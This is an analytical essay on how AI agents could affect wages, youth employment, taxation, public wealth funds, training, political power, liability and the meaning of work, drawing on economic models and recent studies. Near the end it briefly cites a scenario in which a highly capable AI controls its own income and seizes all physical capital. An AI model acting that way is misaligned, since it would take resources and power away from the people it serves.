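A common reply to worries about wages is that even if machines are better than people at everything, people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they will be less far behind machines at some tasks than at others.

Suppose an agent can write ten contracts or ten letters in an hour, and a person can write one contract or four letters. The agent gives up one contract for each letter it writes, but the person gives up only a quarter of a contract, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters. If agents cost $2 an hour, though, a letter from an agent costs 20 cents, so the person can earn at most 80 cents an hour.

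Now suppose that compute is so scarce that every agent is busy writing contracts, which sell for $10 each. An hour of an agent's time is worth $100, so an agent will write letters only if they also sell for $10. The person can then earn up to $40 an hour writing letters. That maximum is 50 times higher than before, even though neither party's abilities have changed. Comparative advantage still determines which job the person should do, but the most that job can pay depends on how scarce compute is.

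Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, also argues that anyone can find a job if they will accept a low enough wage, but that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the wage will buy enough food.

Restrepo explains why the textbook picture of trade, in which both countries specialise and do well, is misleading here. In David Ricardo's original example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set their prices. In an economy with abundant compute, the agents correspond to the large country, so their costs set the prices.

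### A race between automation and investment

Economic models of AGI differ mainly in how much work agents still cannot do and how scarce compute remains. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that keeps rising. On those tasks, one unit of capital (machines, buildings and so on) does the same work as one worker.

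The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one helps little without more of the rest. As long as some tasks need people, people are scarce and wages stay high. Automation lowers pay by pushing workers into fewer remaining tasks. Investment raises pay, because more machine output makes the work people still do more valuable.

With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

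0.5 / (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

where s is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers, set to 1. The wage is the extra output from a little more labour. The formula holds until a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does, and the wage then stays at that level. The table shows the result, with the starting wage set to 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the starting capital | Wage with twice as much capital |
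|---|---|---|
| 61% (the start) | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

If nobody invests, the wage falls nearly two-thirds by the time machines can do 82% of tasks. Doubling the capital more than makes up for the fall in the wage at 80% automation but hardly helps at 90%, and at 100% no amount of investment makes any difference.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios in which people do invest. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of the work but leaves many hard tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the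 ninth year, once investment has caught up.

They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society keeps for people even though machines could do them. If there are a great many of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible.

### Can wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett reaches his gloomier conclusion with a simpler model. In a standard formula for the economy, output is proportional to the product of labour and capital, each raised to a power below 1. With powers of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, multiplying the workforce by ten while capital stays the same cuts the wage by 60%. Agents that can do any job count as extra workers, and Barnett thinks companies could add them much faster than anyone can build capital such as railways.

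If capital also grew tenfold, the wage would return to its old level. But some things, such as land, don't grow. With powers of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers the wage by 21%, and a thousandfold increase halves it. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett expects it might for many years. It can't forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years.

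In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people need to survive, because workers died and labour became scarce again. Agents need only energy and hardware, so they could keep working at a wage on which a person would starve. Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These guesses don't come from the model, and they concern wages, not living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off through other income.

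Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, finds that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. He argues that a small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, work as people did before, and produce as much as they used to. If markets put people where they produce most, and the group stays in the AGI economy, its members must be producing at least that much there.

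His argument applies to workers as a whole, so individuals can still lose. He also assumes that compute and people are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, it has to outbid the data centres for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. Barnett starts from this case, and much of their disagreement is therefore about whether AI will make land and energy scarcer or help to supply more of them.

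Wages in Restrepo's model also have a ceiling, the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. But here r and a are connected. If agents become twice as productive at everything, an hour of compute earns twice as much, so r doubles too and r/a stays the same. If they become twice as productive only at bookkeeping, a doubles for bookkeepers while r barely moves, so their wage ceiling halves. A group of workers is therefore hurt when AI improves at their job faster than at other work.

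Labour's share of income goes to zero in the long run even if nobody takes a pay cut. If total wages stay at $10 trillion while output grows from $20 trillion to $1,000 trillion, labour's share falls from 50% to 1%, and nearly all the rest goes to whoever owns the compute.

Restrepo describes two routes to this point. If compute is the bottleneck, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If it is working out how to automate each task, a group's pay can stay high for years, then drop suddenly when AI learns to do the last task that only they could do. So far, agents seem to fall short in whole jobs mainly because they lack certain abilities, not because they are too expensive, which makes sudden drops more likely.

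### When average AI is worse for ordinary people

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares an AI's ability with that of different people. In its model, each person can solve a certain share of the problems that come up at work. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and, when they get stuck, ask more knowledgeable "solvers", who spend time on each request whether or not they know the answer.

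In Ide and Talamàs's model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and each can do anything a person with that knowledge can do. There is more work than people and agents together can handle, so some agents always work alone, and the rent for an agent equals what it produces by itself. A person who knows exactly as much as the AI earns the same amount, which is the wage ceiling with a = 1. Ide and Talamàs prove that such a person always loses from AI.

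The next table applies their formulas to a population with evenly spread knowledge, where answering a request takes half as long as doing a job. They use the same values in their illustrations. Pay of 1.00 equals the value of one completed job.

| Person | No AI | AI at the median | AI at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Median | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
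| 95th percentile | 1.31 | 1.80 | 0.95 |
| Most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An average AI threatens ordinary workers more than an expert-level one does. An average AI lowers the pay of everyone below about the 65th percentile. Its agents compete for routine work, and the best problem solvers switch from helping people to supervising agents, so people who still do routine work get worse help. An AI at the 95th percentile raises the median person's pay by 14% because it offers cheap expert help, but it lowers the pay of experts, from about the 78th percentile to just below the 99th.

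This result depends on there always being more work to do. Ide and Talamàs also consider a world with more compute than the available work can use. In that world, everyone who knows less than the AI is unemployed, so nobody would have a job if the AI knew more than everyone.

The effect on wages also depends on whether the AI can act by itself. If it can only advise people, the least knowledgeable workers gain most, because they get help without having to compete with agents for routine work. Total output is lower, though, so a government that banned autonomous agents would trade some wealth for more equal pay.

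### Wages that fall only for some workers

In the example by Imas, Koh and Legg, an average AI cut coordinators' pay by a larger share than specialists'. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) also finds that losses depend on a worker's role, but it groups workers by their relationship to AI instead of by skill. AI can replace some workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders. Others, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build it. A third group, including doctors and teachers, uses AI but neither builds it nor competes with it.

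In this model, an agent does the same work as a replaceable worker, so that worker's wage equals the price of AI and falls as AI gets cheaper to produce. The third group's pay rises in line with the economy. The builders' pay rises faster, because AI companies and other firms compete to hire them.

The ratio of the builders' pay to the replaceable workers' pay depends only on how productive the AI industry is, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining some customer service staff as engineers therefore wouldn't close the gap during this transition. If builders account for half the cost of making AI, doubling the industry's productivity quadruples the ratio. If a single company controlled AI, it would charge more and sell less, so the replaceable workers would lose less and the economy would gain less.

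*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that AI lowers wages only if firms can replace labour with AI very easily. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of AI leads firms to use about 10% less labour relative to AI. In Yango's model, AI replaces people in some tasks but makes them more productive overall, and wages rise unless the elasticity exceeds a threshold well above standard estimates.

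Those estimates are a weak guide to AGI's effects because they come from economies without it. A robot arm replaces a welder but not the person who sells the car. An agent that matches the median worker at every part of an office job is, almost by definition, very easy to substitute for that worker. Yango's result is more useful for the next few years, when agents can do only parts of most jobs.

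Only Ide and Talamàs place AI at a particular rank among people, so the other rows of this table involve some interpretation.

| Model | AI equal to the average worker | AI better than anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Wages can grow while some tasks need people, but collapse if AI can do every task | The same, since a machine either can do a task or can't |
| Epoch AI | Wages may rise for years, then fall, possibly below subsistence | The same, probably sooner, since each agent counts as several workers |
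| Restrepo | Compute costs cap pay, but total wages are no lower than before AGI | The same, with a lower cap where AI improves most |
| Ide and Talamàs | The bottom and middle lose, and the top gains | Nobody has a job if compute outruns the available work |
| Jackson and Kanik | Pay falls for people AI can replace and rises for others | The gap widens as AI becomes cheaper |
| Yango | Wages rise unless AI can replace labour very easily | Wages are more likely to fall if greater ability makes replacement easier |

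In most of these models, AI brings wages down only if it can do nearly all the tasks and there is a lot of it. It doesn't have to be better than the best people.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest change in the data so far concerns people at the start of their careers. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used two sets of official US statistics that run to the end of 2025 and to September 2026. They compared jobs that involve many tasks a language model could speed up, known as exposed jobs, with other jobs. In the first set, which covers industries in 21 states, employment changed roughly as follows between 2022 and the end of 2025:

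| Age | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Exposed industries did worse than others for both age groups, but the gap was much larger for the young. After subtracting the older workers' gap, Meng and Chen find a relative decline of about 16% for young workers.

The second set, a monthly survey of households, shows a decline of about 12%. Giving equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month reduces this to 2%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed in this survey, so the decline is mostly relative to other groups.

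Meng and Chen then made the same comparison for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years that followed. They found relative declines of about 15% and 18%, long before chatbots could have been the cause. Exposed industries are largely office-based, and firms in trouble often stop hiring before they lay anyone off. In the earlier episodes, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too, whereas this time it seems to have risen slightly. That makes an ordinary slump a less convincing explanation, although the estimate for older workers is imprecise.

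In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to follow 3.5 million to 5 million US employees a month, at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. They conclude that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed jobs, since 0.89 is 19% less than 1.10. In the data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

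They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. They also found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were not losing them more often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, and did not appear where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is the most direct evidence that AI is involved, because most other explanations don't predict it.

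### Is AI the cause?

Several other things happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and test some of the alternative explanations.

**Interest rates** began to rise in March 2022, and higher rates usually slow hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 after adjusting for interest rates. Their measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates with the measure they used.

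Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. But leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the payroll results, so overhiring can't fully explain them. More generally, employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to other occupations up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and the remaining 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. If the boom fully explained the fall, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

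Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose studies were disrupted by the pandemic and whose job market may have weakened for reasons other than AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Both readings are reasonable, and these data aren't enough to tell which is right.

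**Remote work** may also make firms less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it accounts for little of that link in the payroll data.

ADP's clients also aren't typical of the whole economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in a large official survey, where it could have been zero. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some jobs, but 19% is a poor estimate of the nationwide effect.

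### Studies that find little effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. These findings are consistent with the payroll results, which also show little change overall. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the total.

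Danish evidence conflicts with the idea that AI adoption is hurting young workers. Meng and Chen cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who could see which workplaces had adopted AI and found no early-career decline specific to those workplaces. But a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, and research on British firms with high AI exposure suggests the same. Another US study found that adoption of the coding assistant Copilot was associated with more hiring of junior software engineers.

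Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can misstate AI's effect, because firms choose whether to adopt. A growing firm may buy AI tools and hire graduates for the same reason. Firms that don't adopt may also lose customers to those that do, or stop hiring because they expect to adopt later.

Freelance work reacts faster because each job is a new contract. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both figures cover the same writers, their pay per job fell by about 3%. Other research found that demand fell sharply for freelance writing and translation but rose 24% for machine learning programming.

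### Which predictions can the data test?

If AI had already put a low ceiling on pay in exposed jobs, wages there should be falling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff, so a ceiling might first reduce hiring. They can offer new recruits less, but starting pay for young workers shows no obvious relationship with exposure either. The data leave out bonuses and company shares, and a firm that hires fewer people may choose better candidates, which would raise average starting pay. Even so, the most likely reason pay shows no clear effect is that few agents could do a whole job during this period, so employers had no cheap alternative to workers.

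Automation can also both raise and lower pay within the same occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson, who argue that when machines take over the easy parts of a job, fewer people do it, but those who remain are more expert and earn more. When machines take over the expert parts, pay falls. A mixture of the two could leave average pay unchanged.

The model by Ide and Talamàs fits the employment pattern best. If young workers have less knowledge from experience, an autonomous AI at about the level of routine workers should hurt them and help their seniors. An AI that only advises should not hurt them, which matches the difference between occupations where people use Claude to replace their work and those where they use it for help. But in the model, the workers who are hurt keep working for less pay, while in the payroll data they don't have the jobs at all. Age is also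 only a rough proxy for knowledge.

Jackson and Kanik's prediction about the people who build AI is hard to check with these records because those people receive much of their pay in shares and bonuses. Nobody can yet test what Korinek and Suh, Restrepo or Barnett say about full automation. Rising employment today is consistent with all three, because each allows for wages to stay steady or grow until AI can do most of the work.

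The most useful figure to watch is starting pay for jobs that agents can complete without help and whose results a computer can check. If that pay holds steady while the cost of having agents complete the work falls below it, the simple wage-ceiling argument omits something important.

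## What would change in society beyond pay and jobs?

A firm that replaces a bookkeeper with a copy of Clerk pays rent to whoever owns the model and the chips instead of paying a wage. The money goes to different people, who often pay tax at a lower rate. If enough firms do this, the change affects public budgets, training, politics and people's sense of purpose, even if Clerk is no better at the job than the bookkeeper was. Genewein and colleagues expect that even if the best models stop improving, the mental work today's models can do will become a cheap commodity, which they call "cognitive industrialization".

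### Who gets the money?

When income moves from wages to shareholders, it moves to fewer people, because the capacity for mental work is spread across the population while a few people own most of the shares. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare American Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

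The government may also lose tax revenue. If it taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%, a shift of 5% of national income from wages to capital would reduce revenue by 5% × (0.40 − 0.20) = 1% of national income, even if total income stayed the same.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this effect in the EU economy. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education, and output grows by 12%. If public services grow as fast as people want them to, the deficit before interest still rises by nearly 1% of output. If governments freeze services, the deficit falls by 1.5%. Services could grow by 7.3% without making the deficit worse, compared with the 11.3% that people would want.

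The model leaves out unemployment, which would add to the cost. If foreigners own the new capital, the deficit can rise even when services stay frozen. European governments should probably worry about this, since American companies own most of the leading AI models.

American projections look better, but they depend largely on public spending growing more slowly than the economy, which voters may not accept for 30 years. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, start from an official forecast that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% in 30 years. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth in most of the private sector and everyone's income rises in proportion, debt ends up 39 points lower. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of those points, and extra revenue for only 2. Pensions,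 for example, rise with prices rather than wages after people retire.

In the harshest of the four scenarios, the number of workers falls by 6% and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that debt falls most when income shifts to capital like this. But that scenario also assumes twice as much extra productivity growth, so it doesn't show that job losses help the budget. Harris, Overcash and Mehrotra warn in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* that other effects of AI could cancel more than half of the budget benefit that higher productivity usually brings.

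### Taxing tokens or taxing capital

In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%, and the money would pay for new jobs in areas such as child care and housing construction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models.

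These taxes wouldn't raise much per person. Even on the $1 trillion a year that the leading developers might take in by the end of 2027, a 3% tax would raise $30 billion, or about $88 for each of 340 million Americans. A separate bill would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the bill's sponsor expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which is about $5 per American.

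Gordon and Patel add that a tax on AI can't both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, because a tax that discourages firms from using AI leaves less to tax. They would rather tax all income from capital more heavily. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, favor AI taxes more, partly because firms already know how to pay taxes and Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority. But they warn that companies could move their computing abroad, and that it is hard to define what counts as AI, since a search engine's results, for example, might also end up as training data.

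Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first and then become irrelevant. As AI software becomes abundant, income goes to whatever is still scarce. That includes human work until machines can do every essential task, and after that only physical capital such as chips and robots. Growiec and colleagues define full automation as machines being better than people at every valuable task, but their equations require only that machines can replace people everywhere and keep multiplying, so average human ability would be enough.

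Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controlled AI, taxing its profits wouldn't at first raise enough to compensate displaced workers, because the workers' losses would grow faster than the profits. The government would also have to tax the well-paid people who build AI. Later, the profits alone would be large enough to cover the losses.

One argument for changing taxes applies mainly to average agents. Osmonbekov reports Bill Gates as saying that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Suppose a worker costs an employer $60,000, including $10,000 of payroll tax, and an equally good agent costs $55,000. The firm picks the agent, although the person would be cheaper without the tax. If the agent were ten times as good, the firm would pick it under any plausible tax.

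### Public shares and basic income

The public could own part of the AI companies instead of taxing them every year. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A $7 trillion fund that paid out 5% a year would give each American about $1,030 annually, which would help but would not be enough to live on. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, which would require a fund of about $82 trillion at the same payout rate.

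Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that government ownership would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Sanders replies that the companies would bear any losses. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a government that sends voters a dividend from AI profits has a reason to protect those profits, perhaps even from its own safety rules.

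OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund too, along with higher taxes on capital and a four-day week without a pay cut, according to *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026). OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Giving people shares in machines can have the same effect on incomes as taxing the owners. If Ann owns machines that earn $100 and Bob owns nothing, a 50% tax shared equally leaves Ann with $75 and Bob with $25. Giving Bob a quarter of the machines does the same. Growiec and colleagues slightly prefer shares, because a tax gives Ann a reason to hide her income, move the machines abroad or lobby for smaller payments. But Bob must not be able to sell his shares, or he may soon own nothing again.

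Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally found that it does little to reduce people's willingness to work and somewhat improves their wellbeing. No country has permanently adopted a basic income. In a large American trial by the non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than people who received $50 a month, and their mental health improved, but that improvement faded after the first year. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment there, although more people worked part-time.

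We can learn little from these results about a world without jobs. The people in the trials could still find work, and most of the money came from outside the group that received it. Somebody has to fund a national scheme, and the trials can't show how long they would keep paying.

### How would anyone become an expert?

Junior staff offset part of the cost of their training by doing useful routine work. Suppose a trainee auditor costs a firm $70,000 a year, including a senior colleague's time, and does $60,000 worth of checking. The firm is investing $10,000 a year in a future senior auditor. If AI agents can do the same checking for $5,000, the trainee's work is worth only $5,000 and the investment grows to $65,000 a year.

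A firm may hesitate to pay that much, because a rival can hire the auditor as soon as she is trained. Every firm might therefore sensibly cut back on trainees and hope to hire seniors from the others, until there are too few seniors. Osmonbekov reports that a bill in Congress would give firms a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee they retrain. The bill covers subjects such as machine learning and prompt engineering, so it wouldn't help much with training the auditor.

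Firms have already been hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but it is too early to tell whether this will cause a shortage of experts. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes an older example, in which trainee surgeons got less practice when hospitals used robots. In open surgery the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee gets to operate. With a robot the senior surgeon can do nearly everything alone, so many trainees mostly watched. The few who became good often did so by bending the rules, for example by practising with little supervision.

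Using AI can also reduce how much people learn. In an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things did better than people who just had it write the code.

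Experienced people may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

The best reply to this is that routine work was never a very good way to learn. Pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators, and an AI tutor could give a trainee auditor a hundred fraudulent accounts to examine in a month, more than she might otherwise see in her career. I find this fairly convincing about how people could learn, but it doesn't settle who would pay for the training. Regulators require airlines to train their pilots, but most firms have no such obligation to their staff.

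A shortage of human experts does the most harm when agents have only average ability, because firms still need experts but no longer need the junior work that trained them. If agents were better than the experts too, the shortage would matter less for getting the work done, but there might be nobody left who could check it.

### Bargaining power without work

Suppose 1,000 workers go on strike, and each normally adds $400 a day to the firm's profit. The strike costs the firm $400,000 a day. If the firm can rent agents that do the same work for $50 a day more than it pays each striker, it loses only $50,000 a day. The agents can weaken the strike without being better than the strikers, as long as they are available.

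*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this idea to whole societies, where people could lose influence without AI rebelling or anyone intending it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition pushes each institution to replace people with AI, and an institution that needs people less has less reason to listen to them. Institutions that gain from this can use their money to influence laws and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people.

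*Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes this structural loss of influence from the distorted view of reality that an individual can develop after talking to a chatbot. Someone could see the world clearly and still have no influence over what happens in it.

We can't observe a society that has stopped needing its workers, but governments that get most of their revenue from oil offer a partial comparison. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments have little incentive to look after their people, and that legislators should therefore tax AI while they still have an incentive to. It overstates the case by wrongly claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend a lot on their citizens. These countries are more worrying as examples of how a government can give people plenty of money and still allow them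 very little power.

Political scientists also disagree about how much oil affects democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

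Pensioners are an even stronger reason for doubt. Most of them do no paid work, yet politicians fear them because they vote. If votes are enough to protect people who don't work, they could protect the rest of us too. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and the state still depends on those workers. It's much less clear that votes would protect people if the state needed almost nobody's taxes or labour. Votes would probably still protect people for a long time in a country with strong courts and fair elections, but might not in a weak democracy.

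Above-human ability could change who holds power. If AI agents have only average human ability, power goes to the people who own or command them. Growiec and colleagues describe a scenario in which very capable AI controls its own income and perhaps later seizes all physical capital. Redistribution wouldn't help much then, since there would be no human owners left to tax.

### Ten thousand copies, one mistake

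When an employee makes a costly mistake, a court can usually decide whether to blame her, her employer or both. An AI agent has no money and punishment doesn't deter it, so the responsibility has to fall on the firm that uses it or the company that built it.

Courts have had little trouble with simple cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Someone injured by a faulty AI can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a client whose tax return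 Clerk got wrong.

Firms may be tempted to hold a human supervisor responsible for the agents' decisions, even when the supervisor has too little time to check them. A person who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

Copies of one model can also all make errors at the same time. Suppose ten thousand bookkeepers each have a 1% chance of making a serious error each day. If their errors are independent, about 100 of them make one every day, and the number rarely exceeds 130. If ten thousand Clerks have the same 1% chance but always fail together, there are no serious errors for months, and then all ten thousand sets of books are wrong on the same day. The average is the same, but an insurer that can easily pay for 100 errors a day may go bankrupt on the day it has to pay for 10,000.

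Software doesn't need to be intelligent to cause widespread disruption if many computers run identical copies of it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

Widespread use of the same model can be unfair even when nothing crashes. If ten employers each have a 50% chance of rejecting an applicant, and they decide independently, she has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same answer every time, that chance rises to 1 in 2.

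A developer can correct an error in every copy of an AI system at once, while nobody can correct a bad habit in ten thousand human bookkeepers overnight. It is also easier to sue one company for all the errors than to sue ten thousand bookkeepers. The danger therefore comes mostly from errors that do their damage before anyone notices. A firm can reduce that danger by introducing new versions gradually and using a different system to check the work.

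Better agents would presumably make fewer mistakes, but people would rely on them more and check them less. A senior accountant can spot an average agent's error if she checks its work. If an agent understands the accounts better than any person does, the accountant may not be able to tell an error from a clever idea.

### Is a job more than its pay?

In the 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books, and the men walked more slowly. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company, status and a shared purpose as well as money.

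Later research partly supports her. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies in 2009 and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. This is partly because unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, but people's mental health also tends to worsen after they lose a job and improve after they find another.

The most direct comparison of work with money comes from a refugee camp in Bangladesh. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some Rohingya refugees a paid job, gave others about as much cash without work, and gave a third group very little. The job improved people's wellbeing much more than the cash did, and two-thirds of the workers said they would keep working without pay. The refugees had almost nothing else to do, which must have made the job more attractive than it would be to people with other ways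 to spend their time.

If Jahoda is right, a basic income would replace only part of what people lose. But there is some evidence that the loss of status depends on what other people are doing. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became much happier when they reached retirement, although their days hardly changed. They were no longer failing to do what others expected of them. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurts people less when more people around them are unemployed.

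If AI puts 10% of people out of work, those people may be as miserable as the unemployed are today. If it puts nearly everyone out of work and they have enough to live on, they may feel more like pensioners. A slow transition from the first situation to the second could be the worst part.

People won't much miss some of the lost jobs. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that earlier studies found that jobs that are easier to automate tend to be less satisfying. But those studies rely on data from 2013, when people expected machines to take over repetitive work, and today's models also write, draw and program.

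A cheap machine that does the job only as well as a bookkeeper can make her feel unneeded. Machines better than everyone would do the same to people whose work average machines can't match, such as a mathematician who has spent ten years trying to be the first to prove something. Chess players have faced better machines since the 1990s and still enjoy chess, but hardly any of them ever thought that the world needed their games.
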